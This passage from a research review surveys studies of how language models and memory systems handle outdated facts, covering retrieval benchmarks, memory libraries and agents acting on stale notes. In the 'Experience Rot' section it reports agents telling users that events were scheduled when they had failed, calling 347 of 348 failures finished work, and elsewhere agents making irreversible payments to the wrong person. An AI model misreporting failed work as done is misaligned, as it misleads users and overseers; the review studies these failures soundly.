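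A program then compared each completion with the old and current forms of the call. The table shows how many completions used the old form.

| Retrieved code in the prompt | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Current version only | 0 of 17 | 0 of 17 |
| Old version only | 15 of 17 | 13 of 17 |
| Current version, then old | 4 of 17 | 5 of 17 |
| Old version, then current | 4 of 17 | 5 of 17 |
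| None | 0 of 17 | 0 of 17 |

The models' results with only the current version in view don't rule out simple copying. Weng and colleagues argue that they do, because the models never used the old form in that condition, but a model that copied every signature it saw would also produce no old calls there. The task even told the models to call "the repository helper shown in the retrieved context". With only the old version in view, following that instruction produces an outdated call, and neither model had any sign that a newer version existed. The 15 and 13 outdated calls are a good reason to keep a code index fresh, but they are weak evidence about a model's judgement.

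Adding the current version alongside the old one cut outdated calls from 15 to four for one model and from 13 to five for the other. The prompt gave no dates, so a model choosing at random between the two versions would have used the old form about half the time. Both models used it less often than that. One possible reason is that most of the changes added an argument, and a longer signature may look newer. However, the counts cover only calls to the old form, so some of the remaining completions may have matched neither version.

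Reversing the order of the snippets did not change the totals, but for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B this was partly a coincidence. It made outdated calls on four of the 17 tasks in each order, but only two of those tasks were the same, so the order changed the outcome for four tasks. One of those four counted as an outdated call when both versions were present but not when the old version was alone, which suggests some noise in the automatic matching. GPT-4.1-mini failed on the same five tasks in both orders. These results are too few to overturn the large order effects in HoH.

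### Why the two tests seem to disagree

Poikarayil and colleagues stress that an old statement does harm even when the new one is present, while Weng and colleagues stress that the new version undoes most of the harm. Much of this difference arises because the two groups chose different conditions for comparison. A single table makes it easier to compare how often the models gave the old version.

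| Test and model | Only the current version | Both versions | Only the old version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements, Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 55% | not tested |
| Statements, Qwen3-14B | 0% | 12% | not tested |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 0% | 24% | 88% |
| Code, GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 29% | 76% |

In both tests, adding an old version to a prompt that already contained the current one caused new errors. GPT-4.1-mini made these errors at a higher rate in the code test than Qwen3-14B did in the swap test. The two papers differ mainly in emphasis, because one measures from the left column and the other from the right.

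A gap remains between 55% and 24% for two models of the same size and family, and prior belief is a likely cause. Without retrieved code, neither model ever wrote the old form of a call, so training gave that form no visible advantage. In the statement test, however, training favoured the old value almost every time.

The type of task may contribute for a related reason. *Task Matters* (2026) tested open models on tasks that rely to different degrees on parametric knowledge, and found that conflicts between context and memory hurt performance more when the task relied more on that knowledge. Calling a project's own helper function depends almost entirely on the supplied code, whereas a question about Elvis Presley's marriage can be answered from memory. The paper also found that asking a model to explain its answer made it rely more on the context, which helped on tasks that needed only the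 context but hurt on tasks that needed the model's own knowledge.

The prompts also differed. Only the statement test's prompt included an exact rule for recognising the newer version. On that basis alone, Qwen2.5-7B should have made fewer errors than its coding counterpart, not more, which makes the gap more surprising.

Finally, the sample has only 17 tasks. By the same 95% interval that Weng and colleagues use for their main result, four failures out of 17 could reflect a true rate from about 10% to 47%, and five failures a rate from about 13% to 53%. The researchers had also dropped two tasks that Qwen2.5-Coder-7B could not complete even with the current code. The effect remains when those tasks are included, with 15 outdated calls in 19 tasks when only the old version was present. The sample is large enough to show that old code misleads these models, but too small to tell whether the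 mixed condition is a small problem or a large one.

### Values overwritten many times

Both tests involve at most one old version of each fact, but a long record may hold dozens. A hospital log might list a patient's blood pressure as 120 on arrival, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge, and someone may want only the last figure. Psychologists call it proactive interference when earlier memories make a later one harder to recall. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) adapts a standard experiment on this effect for language models.

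The model reads a stream of pairs such as "visual art: Pollock" and "tools: hammer". Each of 46 categories appears repeatedly, with a different value each time, and the categories are mixed at random. The prompt then asks for the current value of every category, meaning the last one given. The researchers varied the number of values per category from three to 400. They tested models up to May 2025, ranging from 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters.

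Accuracy fell roughly in a straight line when they plotted it against the logarithm of the number of values:

accuracy ≈ *a* − *b* × log(*n*)

Here *n* is the number of values per category, and *a* and *b* differ between models. Under this formula, accuracy falls by about the same number of percentage points each time *n* doubles. If going from 10 values to 20 lowers a model's accuracy by 15 points, going from 20 to 40 lowers it by another 15. At 400 values, accuracy had fallen to zero for all but one of the medium-sized models, while the largest kept fairly high accuracy.

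More values also make the prompt longer, so Wang and Sun ran a second version with a fixed length. The stream always had 46 categories, each with 125 or 350 values, and only the number of categories in the final question changed. Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta, was almost perfect when asked about two categories and scored below 5% when asked about all 46. Wang and Sun take this as evidence that interference, not length, limits accuracy.

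The same result is reassuring for someone with a single question. Each of those two categories had more than a hundred outdated values in the prompt, and the model still found the current one. The collapse came from asking for dozens of current values at once. A customer asking about one refund period is closer to the easy end of this experiment, although an agent tracking many changing values may be closer to the hard end.

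Wang and Sun found that telling a model to ignore earlier updates helped little. They inserted sentences such as an instruction to forget all previous updates to a category. At 100 values per category, this improved accuracy by less than ten points, and the remaining errors clustered just before the inserted sentence. Asking the model to first state where the answer would be did not help, even when it correctly said that the answer was at the end. A fake exchange in the middle of the stream did help. In it, the user asks for the current values, the assistant replies, and the user starts a new list. With this exchange, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 values as it normally did at 30 to 45. The exchange works by making the model give less weight to everything before it, including older information that may still be needed. Xie (2026), in *Learning to Forget*, instead trained a component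 that suppresses superseded entries inside the model, but tested it only on a toy model with 793,000 parameters.

In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (March 2026), Chattaraj and Raj repeated the test on 39 models with an added question. They gave each model the same kind of stream and asked for either the first or the last value of each category. With three values per category, average accuracy was about 94% for both. With 300, it was 25% for the first value and 3% for the last. Every model scored better overall on first values than on last values. People in comparable experiments usually show the opposite pattern.

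Chattaraj and Raj suggest that this follows from how these models process text. Each token can draw on the tokens before it but not those after it, so the earliest tokens can influence everything that follows. They proposed this explanation after seeing their results and did not examine the models' internals to confirm it.

The models differ greatly from one another, which the averages don't show. Chattaraj and Raj score each model's accuracy on last values by the area under its curve on a logarithmic scale, with a maximum of about 188. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 170.3, GPT-5 scored 99.2, and Llama 3.2 1B scored 1.0. A severe decline is therefore not inevitable for this kind of model. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o4-mini both scored exactly 22.0, the score a model would get if it were perfect at three values and scored zero from ten upwards. Such a sudden collapse looks more like a problem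 with the instructions or the output than like interference that builds up gradually.

The two studies also differ on whether larger models do better. Parameter count explained part of the variation in Wang and Sun's results but almost none in Chattaraj and Raj's, whose sample included many more models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token.

### Old values or invented ones

A model that doesn't give the current value may give an old one or invent one. Wang and Sun report that the errors change as the number of values per category grows. With few values, the errors are mostly values from just before the current one. With more, the errors spread back to much earlier values, and a small share are values that never appeared in the stream. With the most values, the models increasingly return invented values, although many errors still come from the start of the stream.

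Chattaraj and Raj sorted 9,753 wrong answers to the question about last values and found that almost none were invented. The answers came from 54 models, including 15 that had not completed every level.

| What the model gave instead of the last value | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| An earlier value from the same category | 56.1% |
| No value | 42.5% |
| A value from another category | 0.7% |
| A near match | 0.7% |
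| A value that was nowhere in the stream | 0.2% |

Only 8.6% of the missing values came with an explicit refusal. The rest came with no explanation, so most were not abstentions in any useful sense.

The studies also differ on which old values the models return. With only three values per category, Chattaraj and Raj found that the wrong answers came mainly from the beginning of the stream, while Wang and Sun found that errors at low levels came from just before the end.

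Differences in counting could explain part of the disagreement about invention. Wang and Sun count a value as invented if it is absent from "the update history". If they mean the category's own history, their count would include values borrowed from other categories, which Chattaraj and Raj list separately. But borrowed values were only 0.7% of the errors in the larger study, so this can't explain much. How the studies handled broken output may matter more. Chattaraj and Raj dropped any session in which they could extract answers for fewer than half of the categories. Wang and Sun report invention mainly where accuracy has collapsed, and the dropped sessions may have included the same kind of breakdown.

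Guesses are also hard to detect in this test. At the highest level, each category's 300 values came from a pool of 478 to 624, so a random guess from the pool would match a supplied value about half the time or more. Some apparent memories of old values may therefore be lucky guesses. Correcting for this would at most roughly triple the 0.2%, leaving it below 1%.

The larger study gives the better estimate for output that is still coherent, because it sorts thousands of errors into explicit categories. Wang and Sun's result is still a reason to expect a badly overloaded model to invent facts. Neither study supports the idea that a few outdated texts commonly make a model invent facts.

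The tests with one old version support this more directly. In the swap test, none of the 296 answers introduced a third value. Two answers named both the old and the new value. One was the reply about Harare and Paris, and the other answered a question about the author of *Our Mutual Friend* with "Charles Darwin (incorrect, replaced by Charles Dickens)". The second reply is a kind of blend, but both names were in the list.

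In the code test, 16 of each model's 17 completions matched neither the old nor the current signature when no code was retrieved. When the prompt included the old version, most completions matched the old signature. These completions would still fail, but a programmer could trace the mistake to an earlier version of the project.

These experiments therefore produced many hallucinations if the word means any false statement but, except with the most overloaded prompts, very few if it means only content that no source supports.

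## Memory stores that hold several versions of a fact

In the swap test and the code test, the researchers chose which versions of a fact the model saw, but in an agent's long-term memory, a retriever selects them from a store that may hold every value the fact ever had. A designer can deal with the old values when a new note arrives, when the retriever ranks the notes, or when the model reads them. Murshed's benchmark, StaleBench, compares all three options on the same facts and shows that a fix can produce excellent ranking results and still make the answers worse.

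### 892 facts that changed

StaleBench takes its facts from Wikidata, a public database that records the years in which a statement was true. Murshed kept 892 facts that had exactly one value in every year from 2010 to 2020 and changed at least once, such as a cyclist's team or a politician's office. On average, each had about two values. A template turns each value into a sentence like "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe". The sentences enter the store in chronological order, with the year kept outside the text. The question names the person but not the team, as in "Which team does Peter Sagan play for now?" The correct answer is Wikidata's value for the final year, so the benchmark doesn't rely on a model to determine which version is current.

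The main results cover 468 of these facts, which produce 995 sentences. A retriever using embeddings ranked an outdated version first for 53.0% of the questions, the current version for 46.4%, and a different fact for 0.6%. It nearly always found the right fact but picked among its versions more or less at random. It picked the current version 48% of the time when the store held two versions and 29% when it held three or more. BM25 did slightly worse, ranking an outdated version first for 59.2% of the questions. These rates apply only to questions about facts that have changed, and most of what a real memory holds never changes.

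### Why sorting by date made one reader worse

The simplest repair takes the two sentences most similar to the question and puts the newer one first. It raised the share of questions for which the current version ranked first from 46% to 92.5%. Murshed then gave the top five sentences, without their years, to two language models. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B fell from 55.8% to 32.9%, while that of GLM-4.6, a newer and larger model from Z.ai, rose from 61.1% to 67.7%.

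Sorting only reordered the top five sentences, so the share of contaminated sets, which contain both a current and an outdated version of the fact, stayed at 97.4%.

The prompt listed the best result first and put the question at the end. Ranking the current sentence higher therefore moved it away from the question and left an outdated one closer to it. To test whether the order mattered, Murshed built prompts by hand, with and without the year beside each sentence. The table shows the share of correct answers.

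| Sentences about the fact, in order | Qwen2.5-14B | GLM-4.6 | Qwen2.5-14B, years shown | GLM-4.6, years shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current only | 99.1% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 98.5% |
| Outdated, then current | 85.0% | 63.7% | 97.0% | 97.2% |
| Current, then outdated | 31.4% | 59.2% | 92.5% | 93.8% |
| Outdated only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

When no years are given, Qwen2.5-14B mostly repeats whichever value comes last. A smaller model in the same family did the same in HoH, where it scored best with the current passage at the end. Reversing the five date-sorted results raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy from 32.9% to 70.3%. Sorting by date can therefore lower its accuracy by 23 points or raise it by 14, depending on the order in which the program prints the list. Order affects GLM-4.6 much less, but one outdated sentence lowered its accuracy by at least 35 points in either position.

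These errors are weak evidence about the readers' judgement, because two undated sentences that name different teams don't show which is current. GLM-4.6's results of about 60% are close to what guessing would produce. The store had a year attached to each sentence, but the prompt did not include the years.

### The same first result, 66 points apart

Sorted and unsorted results differ both in which sentence comes first and in what surrounds it. Murshed separated these effects by comparing two policies. Both identify the subject of the question, gather that subject's sentences and rank the newest first. One keeps every old version in the store, while the other removes the old version when a new one arrives. They return the same first sentence for all 468 questions, so only the other four results can differ.

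| | Old versions kept | Old versions removed |
|---|---|---|
| First result is current | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Top five contaminated | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B correct | 32.7% | 98.3% |
| GLM-4.6 correct | 68.4% | 97.9% |
| Qwen2.5-14B correct, years shown | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| GLM-4.6 correct, years shown | 95.7% | 97.2% |

The two policies would score the same on a benchmark that checks only the first result. If the benchmark instead checked whether the current version is anywhere in the top five, the policy that keeps everything would score higher, even though both readers do worse with it when the years are hidden. Removing old versions also makes room for sentences about other subjects, so the contradiction may not explain the whole gap. But the hand-built prompts contain only the contradiction, and they show losses of a similar size.

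Contamination is also an incomplete measure, because a top five that holds only outdated versions counts as uncontaminated. Deleting the current version from a store could therefore improve its score, so Murshed always reports contamination alongside the share of questions for which the current version was present.

Showing the year nearly closes the gap and takes almost no extra effort, but it works only if the reader has both versions to compare. When the prompt contained only an outdated sentence, both readers repeated the old value almost every time, whether or not the year was shown. The dates also have to be right. After Murshed shuffled the dates among the sentences, sorting by date put the current version first for only 48.4% of the questions, about as often as without sorting. That test measured only the ranking, but a reader comparing wrong years has no better information for choosing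 between the versions.

The 98.3% is probably close to the best case, because each StaleBench sentence states one fact in a few words. HoH's models made many errors on real Wikipedia text, even when the passages had dates.

### Two ways to retire a fact

A store can retire the old version of a fact when the new one arrives, instead of leaving the reader to compare them. It can overwrite the old entry, or keep it but mark it as invalid and have the retriever prefer valid entries. Both methods depend on recognising that two sentences concern the same fact. The sentence with the 60-day refund limit has to match the one with the 30-day limit, but not a sentence that gives 30 days for exchanges. If the store misses a match, it keeps both versions as current, and it retires a fact that is still true if it matches sentences about different things.

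Matching is easy when every sentence repeats the subject's full name, but real notes tend to give the full name once, such as "Marcelo Ebrard", and then write "Ebrard". The table shows how often the current version came first under overwriting, both with full names throughout and with short forms, where they existed, in the later sentences.

| How the store matches facts | Full names | Short forms |
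|---|---|---|
| Exact name | 97.2% | 16.9% |
| Embedding similarity above a threshold | 85.9% | 51.3% |
| GLM-4.6 compares the sentences | 84.6% | 45.9% |
| Similar spelling to a listed name | 96.8% | 71.4% |
| List of names with their short forms | 97.2% | 77.6% |
| Perfect matching | 97.9% | 82.7% |

Perfect matching still falls short because the retriever may not connect a question about Marcelo Ebrard with a sentence about "Ebrard". Applying the spelling method to the question as well as the stored sentences raised its result from 71.4% to 83.1%. However, the lists contained exactly the people and organisations in the test questions, which would be impossible in a real store. With a list of 2,995 names, the gap between the spelling method and perfect matching grew from 11 points to 29.

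When GLM-4.6 made a mistake, it usually failed to merge versions of the same fact. Even with full names, it kept the versions separate for 27.6% of facts, although the right candidate was nearly always among the four it could choose from. The similarity threshold led to a more serious mistake, overwriting one fact with another. Murshed audited 482 overwrites made with full names and found that 73 replaced a sentence about a different fact and that 26 facts disappeared from the store.

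Marking entries as invalid instead of overwriting them makes such mistakes reversible. With good matching, the two methods were equally accurate, though marking left 995 entries in the store and overwriting left 467. With the similarity threshold, marking was slightly less accurate, at 82.1% compared with 85.9% for overwriting.

Overwriting also works only if reports arrive in order, because an old report that arrives late replaces the current value. When Murshed made this happen to a tenth of the facts, exact name matching dropped from 97.2% to 87.5%, and when it happened to half of them, to 48.6%. Contamination stayed at zero because the reader received a single wrong sentence with nothing to contradict it. Overwriting only when the incoming sentence has a later date prevents these errors, provided the dates are right. It would not have helped the shop whose employee copied the old refund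 terms into a newer help article.

### Mem0, Graphiti, LangMem and ERASE

Developers can already install software that does some of this. Murshed ran three such systems, Mem0, Graphiti and LangMem, on 150 of the facts. *Language Modeling with Editable External Knowledge* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a fourth method, ERASE, and reported gains of 6 to 13 points over ordinary RAG on news articles and conversations. No packaged release of ERASE was available, so Murshed rebuilt it from the description. Each system uses a language model to manage the notes. Qwen2.5-14B then answered from each system's top five results, without dates.

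| System | Model managing the notes | Correct, full names | Correct, short forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | none | 57.3% | 42.7% |
| Mem0 0.1.118 | Qwen2.5-14B | 72.0% | 50.0% |
| Mem0 2.0.11 | Qwen2.5-14B | 62.7% | 58.0% |
| Graphiti, default search | Qwen2.5-14B | 59.3% | 43.3% |
| Graphiti, valid facts first | Qwen2.5-14B | 89.3% | 77.3% |
| LangMem | Qwen2.5-14B | 83.3% | 60.0% |
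| LangMem | GLM-4.6 | 61.3% | 41.3% |
| ERASE | Qwen2.5-14B | 86.7% | 80.7% |
| ERASE | GLM-4.6 | 98.0% | 81.3% |
| Perfect matching, overwriting | none | 100% | 95.3% |

The older Mem0 release asks a model whether to add, update or delete a note, while the newer one only adds. Murshed presents this as the removal of a safeguard from the default path without a change to the documented interface. But Mem0 announced the change in its *Open Source* guide for upgrading users, which lists breaking changes and states that the new method has no update or delete step. Mem0's *the token efficient memory algorithm* explains that overwriting sometimes erased key details and deleting sometimes removed facts that mattered later. The choice is defensible, and with short forms the newer release did better than the older one. However, about 95% of its top-five result lists contained both an old and a current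 value, and neither release returns a validity date that would help a reader choose between them. Mem0 reports high scores for the new method on two general memory benchmarks, LoCoMo and LongMemEval, but these test broad recall more than the handling of changed facts.

The older release also shows how easily a test can overrate such a system. Its first result was current for 91.3% of questions when judged by the labels that linked each note to its source, but for 57.3% when judged by the notes' text. Some updates had attached the new sentence's label to a note that still gave the old value.

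Graphiti is the open-source engine behind the memory service Zep. According to Zep's *Mem0 Migration*, "new data automatically invalidates old", and in Murshed's test Graphiti marked 157 facts as invalid, against 179 actual changes. But its default search did not use these marks. For 96 of the 150 questions it ranked an invalid fact above a valid one, and the reader model did barely better than with a store that keeps everything. Moving the valid facts to the top of the same results raised the reader model's accuracy from 59.3% to 89.3%. The library can filter out invalid facts, but a developer must switch the filter on. Murshed tested only the open-source library, and Zep's hosted service may search differently.

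LangMem revises notes in place. This worked fairly well when Qwen2.5-14B managed the notes, but GLM-4.6 merged the sentences into career summaries that list every team with its dates. A quarter of the notes that came first mentioned years after 2020, although none of the supplied sentences did. GLM-4.6 had added facts from its own training, including Sagan's later team. Over a third of the reader's answers then matched neither the current value nor an old one. Some of them may be true today, because the benchmark's current values date from 2020. The controlled tests with one old version produced almost no values from outside the prompt, but here GLM-4.6 had already written such values into the memory, and they reached the prompt from there.

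ERASE looks up the five stored facts nearest to each new sentence and has a model keep, rewrite or delete each one. With GLM-4.6, it came within two points of perfect matching. With Qwen2.5-14B, it deleted facts about people the new sentence never mentioned, and no version of the fact appeared in the results for 13.3% of the questions, compared with 1.3% with GLM-4.6. With short forms, even GLM-4.6 often left the old value in place because the outdated fact was not among the five ERASE looked up.

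This comparison used only 150 facts and one reader, so differences of a few points mean little. The choice of model also had effects unrelated to updating. Mem0's standard instructions are to collect facts about the user, and GLM-4.6 followed them so literally that it saved nothing from 307 of the 329 sentences.

### Rules, ledgers and version-aware indexes

Some developers avoid language models for this step. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) presents MemStrata, which reduces a sentence to a subject, a relation and a value. If a new sentence has the same subject and relation as a stored one but a different value, MemStrata ends the old entry's validity period and adds a new entry. It thus keeps a record of which value replaced which, called a supersession ledger, and the retriever searches only the entries that are still valid.

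Yadav argues that similarity could never do this job, because corrections resemble the original sentence slightly more than restatements do (an average similarity of 0.812 against 0.800 in a set of 98 pairs). Similarity therefore can't distinguish corrections from restatements, but a store that overwrites old sentences doesn't need to, since replacing a sentence with a restatement loses little. This is why a plain similarity threshold could still reach 85.9% in StaleBench.

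Yadav, who develops MemStrata, tested it on four sets of 20 to 30 changes in software projects, such as a session timeout that goes from 1,800 to 3,600 seconds. MemStrata answered 95% to 100% of the questions correctly, while plain RAG answered 20% to 47% correctly, in large part because it often declined to answer. When the prompt demanded an answer, RAG gave the old value in 15% to 40% of cases and MemStrata in 0% to 3%. Yadav goes too far in claiming that RAG's design makes this error unavoidable. The old and new sentences were identical apart from the value and had no dates, so the model had almost nothing to choose by. Adding the year fixed the same problem in StaleBench. Sentences this uniform are also ideal for MemStrata's rule. On messier text, the share of changes that MemStrata could process fell from about 97% to about 44%.

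Zerhoudi and colleagues use a more cautious rule in their index. A newer statement retires an older one only if at least two independent sources support it, which protects the store against a single mistaken note. The rule works poorly when a fact has only one official source. If a shop's old and new refund policies each appeared on a single page, the index would mark both as contested. In their test on TimeQA, the share of retrieved facts that were valid at the time in question rose from 84.0% to 93.1%, and the share of answers with conflicting facts fell from 16.1% to 7.2%. They say this involved no loss of recall, but their results show recall falling from 49.7% to 34.3%. Most of the improvement came from the validity periods. Marking facts as deprecated made no measurable difference, because only 84 of 69,903 facts had that status.

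Documents with version numbers are easier to handle because the numbers show which texts belong together. *VersionRAG* (2025) builds an index that records the order of versions and what changed between them. It answered 94.4% of questions about software documents correctly, 27 to 54 percentage points more than ordinary retrieval, in a test its developers built. Xu's system, which archives old versions and lowers their scores, cut outdated answers from 35% to 13.3% on the artificial policy collection. *MoM* (2026), a memory that uses a new value as soon as it arrives but keeps the old one, cut outdated answers from 19.4% to 10.9% on questions about updated facts. These two results also come from the systems' own developers, and nobody has compared the systems on the same questions. *MEMOIR* (2026) describes a similar method that retires old entries without deleting them, but its full-scale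 test for outdated answers has not yet been run.

### What deletion costs

Murshed warns against overwriting when the history itself is the record, as in audits, legal compliance and disputed claims about a person. Such cases can be as ordinary as a shop overwriting its 30-day rule and losing the right answer for purchases made under that rule.

A fact can also be lost when the store follows its rule correctly. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) tested memory systems on the lives of fictional users. One system had filed a user's permanent allergy under their current state of health, so when the user caught a cold, the cold superseded the allergy. A real assistant that made this error could injure someone.

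Keeping one value per fact also works badly when several values are true at once. In a larger version of StaleBench, where most facts had more than one valid value in some year, a store with perfect matching returned 89.0% of the currently valid values in its top five. A store that kept everything and favoured recent sentences returned 94.0%.

Spencer compared two ways of storing old values, using questions about the past. The system that kept each version as a separate linked entry answered 72 of 81 questions correctly, and the system that wrote the old value into the current note answered 79. Spencer, who develops a memory library that uses the second design, attributes the difference to separate old entries putting outdated values back in front of the model. The systems also differed in other ways, so the cause is uncertain. For the shop, the second design would mean a single note reading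 "60 days for purchases from 1 June, 30 days for earlier ones." That note gives the right limit for a lamp bought before or after the change.

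## Agents that act on an old note despite a current reading

An agent with tools can book a room, send a payment or change a setting. If it relies on an outdated note, its action will be wrong and may take effect before anyone reads the agent's output.

*When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that repays a friend for dinner. The first time, it looks up the friend's phone number in the contacts app, finds the matching payment account, sends the money and saves the account in its memory. The number later passes to someone else. The next time the user asks, the assistant finds its note, skips the lookup and pays a stranger. This mistake can be harder to fix than a wrong answer about a phone number, because the user may not get the money back.

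In Ren and Zhang's simulated apps, agents with an ordinary retrieval memory made 143 irreversible actions on the wrong target after such changes, while agents with no memory made one. The researchers had altered the relevant record in every one of these tests, so the count is weak evidence of how often this happens in normal use. These agents never looked at the current record. It is more surprising when an agent follows an old note even though the current value is already in its prompt.

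### Room A or Room B

Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, tested this with short scenarios. In one, a model has to book a room for a meeting and chooses among three options. A calendar entry in the prompt correctly gives Room B, but a stored note gives Room A. They also ran the scenario with no note and with a note that agrees with the calendar.

The room booking is one of 150 scenarios in the Safety suite, where the prompt always contains the current value. The Benefit suite has another 150 scenarios that leave the current value out, so a model without the stored note can only guess.

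Hu and Ramachandran measure two things. Reliance is the share of trials in which the model acts on the old value. Net harm is the accuracy that the model loses compared with having no memory:

net harm = accuracy without memory − accuracy with the outdated note

The same reliance on outdated notes can cause very different amounts of harm, depending on how accurate the model would be without them. A model that follows every outdated note gets nothing right. In the Benefit suite, it would have guessed right about a third of the time without the note, so its accuracy drops by about 35 points. In the Safety suite, it would have been right almost every time, so its accuracy drops by nearly 100 points.

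The tests used four Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In the Benefit suite, the models followed the outdated note in 92% to 100% of trials. Hu and Ramachandran call this over-trust, which seems too harsh because the prompt contained no other value and the models had to pick an option instead of asking the user. When the memory held both the old and the current value, the two larger models chose the old one at most 1% of the time, while the two smaller ones chose it about half the time.

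### A note that looks newer

The Safety suite is a better test of judgement because the right answer is always available to the model. Hu and Ramachandran made the outdated note more convincing in steps, for example by giving it a later date. The table shows how much the models relied on the note at each step. Without a note, every model answered correctly at least 98% of the time.

| Outdated note | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
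|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 19% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Level 1 | 48% | 43% | 9% | 2% |
| Level 2 | 43% | 45% | 83% | 94% |
| Level 3 | 63% | 72% | 93% | 100% |

The 8B model never followed the plain note and always followed the most convincing one. At level 3 it booked Room A, and in a travel scenario it sent the user to gate A4 although the prompt gave B12 as the current gate.

To find out which features affected reliance, the researchers varied four of them independently, which gives 16 versions of each scenario. Each figure below is the average reliance in the eight versions with a feature minus the average in the eight without it, in percentage points.

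| Change to the outdated note | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the label that marks it as a note | +23 | +39 | +30 | +32 |
| Date it later than the current entry | +26 | +15 | +52 | +56 |
| Attribute it to an official source | +13 | +11 | +12 | +14 |
| Place it before the current entry | +22 | −1 | −14 | −11 |

A later date had by far the largest effect on the 4B and 8B models. A one-day gap was enough, and longer gaps added little. In a separate test, putting the label back removed this effect. It can't have done so fully in the main experiment, because the date's average effect on the 8B model exceeded 50 points, which would be impossible if the date had made no difference to labelled notes.

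The smallest Qwen3 model was more likely to follow the outdated note when it came first, and the two larger ones when it came last. Of three Llama models, the 3B and 8B versions also relied more on a note that came last, but position made almost no difference to the 1B version, so the preference for the first item may be specific to the smallest Qwen3 model. The effect of a later date also appeared in the Llama models, at 53 points for the 3B version and 41 for the 8B.

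A false later date makes an outdated note look like an update. Someone who finds a calendar entry from Monday and a note from Tuesday might reasonably conclude that the meeting has moved. The larger models read the dates correctly when the researchers asked about them, so they were probably applying a sensible rule to a false date. Such dates can occur in practice, for example when a program saves an old note again and records the new date. But the 100% figure measures how easily a misleading date can fool the model, and the 0% for a plain note is closer to the effect of an ordinary outdated note.

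The results are also a limited guide to how deployed agents behave. The calendar reading was a line of text in the prompt, so the models never had to call a tool or decide whether to check one, and they were far smaller than the models behind most commercial agents. Turning on step-by-step reasoning left the 8B model's reliance at 100%, but Hu and Ramachandran tried this only in the Benefit suite, where reasoning could not have revealed the current value.

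The problem also occurs with documents. When the researchers presented the same wrong item as a document instead of a memory, the three smaller models followed it more often, and the 8B model showed no clear difference.

### The same mistake with working tools

In *Experience Rot*, Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) gave six newer models executable tools. In one task, an agent schedules an event and lists the participants in a field called "attendees". The calendar service renames the field "guests" without notice. For the next event, the tool definition in the prompt lists "guests", but the agent may still write "attendees". The service accepts the request, ignores the unknown field and stores an event with no participants. The agent then tells the user that it has scheduled the event.

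When the tool definition showed the change, agents with outdated experience succeeded in 49% of tasks. Agents that had never used the tool succeeded in at least 88%. Across the tests with complete documentation, the experienced agents reported 347 of their 348 failures as finished work.

Other changes were harder to notice. For example, a priority scale of 1 to 4 might change from "1 is highest" to "4 is highest" while the documentation gives only the range. With changes like this, agents with no experience succeeded in 63% of tasks, agents with valid experience in 100%, and agents with outdated experience in 23%. Nothing in the prompt revealed the changes, so the low score is weaker evidence of poor judgement than the result for the renamed field. An agent could still have found the error by reading back what the service had stored.

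The outdated information here is a way of using a tool, not a fact about the user, but the tests show that newer models with real tools can also overlook a current reading. They also suggest that prewritten histories can hide the problem. When the researchers replaced the agent's own earlier task with one they had written, success after a change rose from 46% to 88%. The prewritten task included a check of the stored result, which the agents copied along with the rest.

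### When news about one thing changes another

Room A and Room B are clearly conflicting answers to the same question. Often, though, a new fact makes an old one obsolete without referring to it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who cycles ten miles to work and later complains that a leg cast has to stay on for six more weeks. The user doesn't mention commuting, but the assistant should stop recommending cycle routes.

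STALE contains 400 such scenarios, each spread over 50 conversations with a total of about 150,000 tokens. In half of them, the old and new statements concern the same thing, such as living in Seattle and then setting up utilities in a new Portland apartment. In the other half, the new fact invalidates the old one only through its consequences, as the cast does. Each scenario has three kinds of question:

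- A direct question asks about the old fact: does the user still commute by bike?
- A question with an outdated premise takes the old fact for granted: since the user enjoys cycling to work, which scenic route could they take tomorrow?
- A practical request mentions neither fact: what is the best way to get to the office tomorrow morning?

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall score of the models in the May 2026 paper, at 55.2%, while GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%. The table compares Gemini with CUPMem, a memory system that Chao and colleagues built on the much weaker GPT-4o-mini.

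| Question | Gemini, same subject | Gemini, implied change | CUPMem, same subject | CUPMem, implied change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 92% | 69% | 91% | 89% |
| Outdated premise | 30% | 14% | 78% | 75% |
| Practical request | 71% | 55% | 32% | 43% |

Gemini usually recognised an outdated fact when a question asked about it, but accepted the same fact when the question assumed it. HoH found a few cases in which a model judged both versions of a fact correctly and still answered wrongly. The gap between recognising an outdated fact and answering correctly is much larger in STALE, perhaps because the question itself makes the model more likely to use the old fact.

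A model can score low without following the old fact, because vague plans and claims not to know also fail under the grading rules. Some of the implied changes are uncertain. In one scenario, a user who has settled in Portland later mentions finding a bark scorpion that dry heat had driven indoors and into a boot. The benchmark treats this as evidence that the user has left Portland, but someone on a desert holiday could say the same. Human experts reviewed every scenario, and the automatic grader agreed with human graders on 95.8% of a sample, but neither check makes the inference certain.

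LightMem, an existing memory system, retrieved the new evidence for 67.8% of the practical requests but still failed on 78.6% of those. In one case, a user had moved from Seattle to Austin. LightMem's model correctly answered that the user no longer lived in Seattle, but it supplied Seattle neighbourhood resources when asked for them. The old note ranked first in the results for that question, and the highest-ranked note about Austin was tenth.

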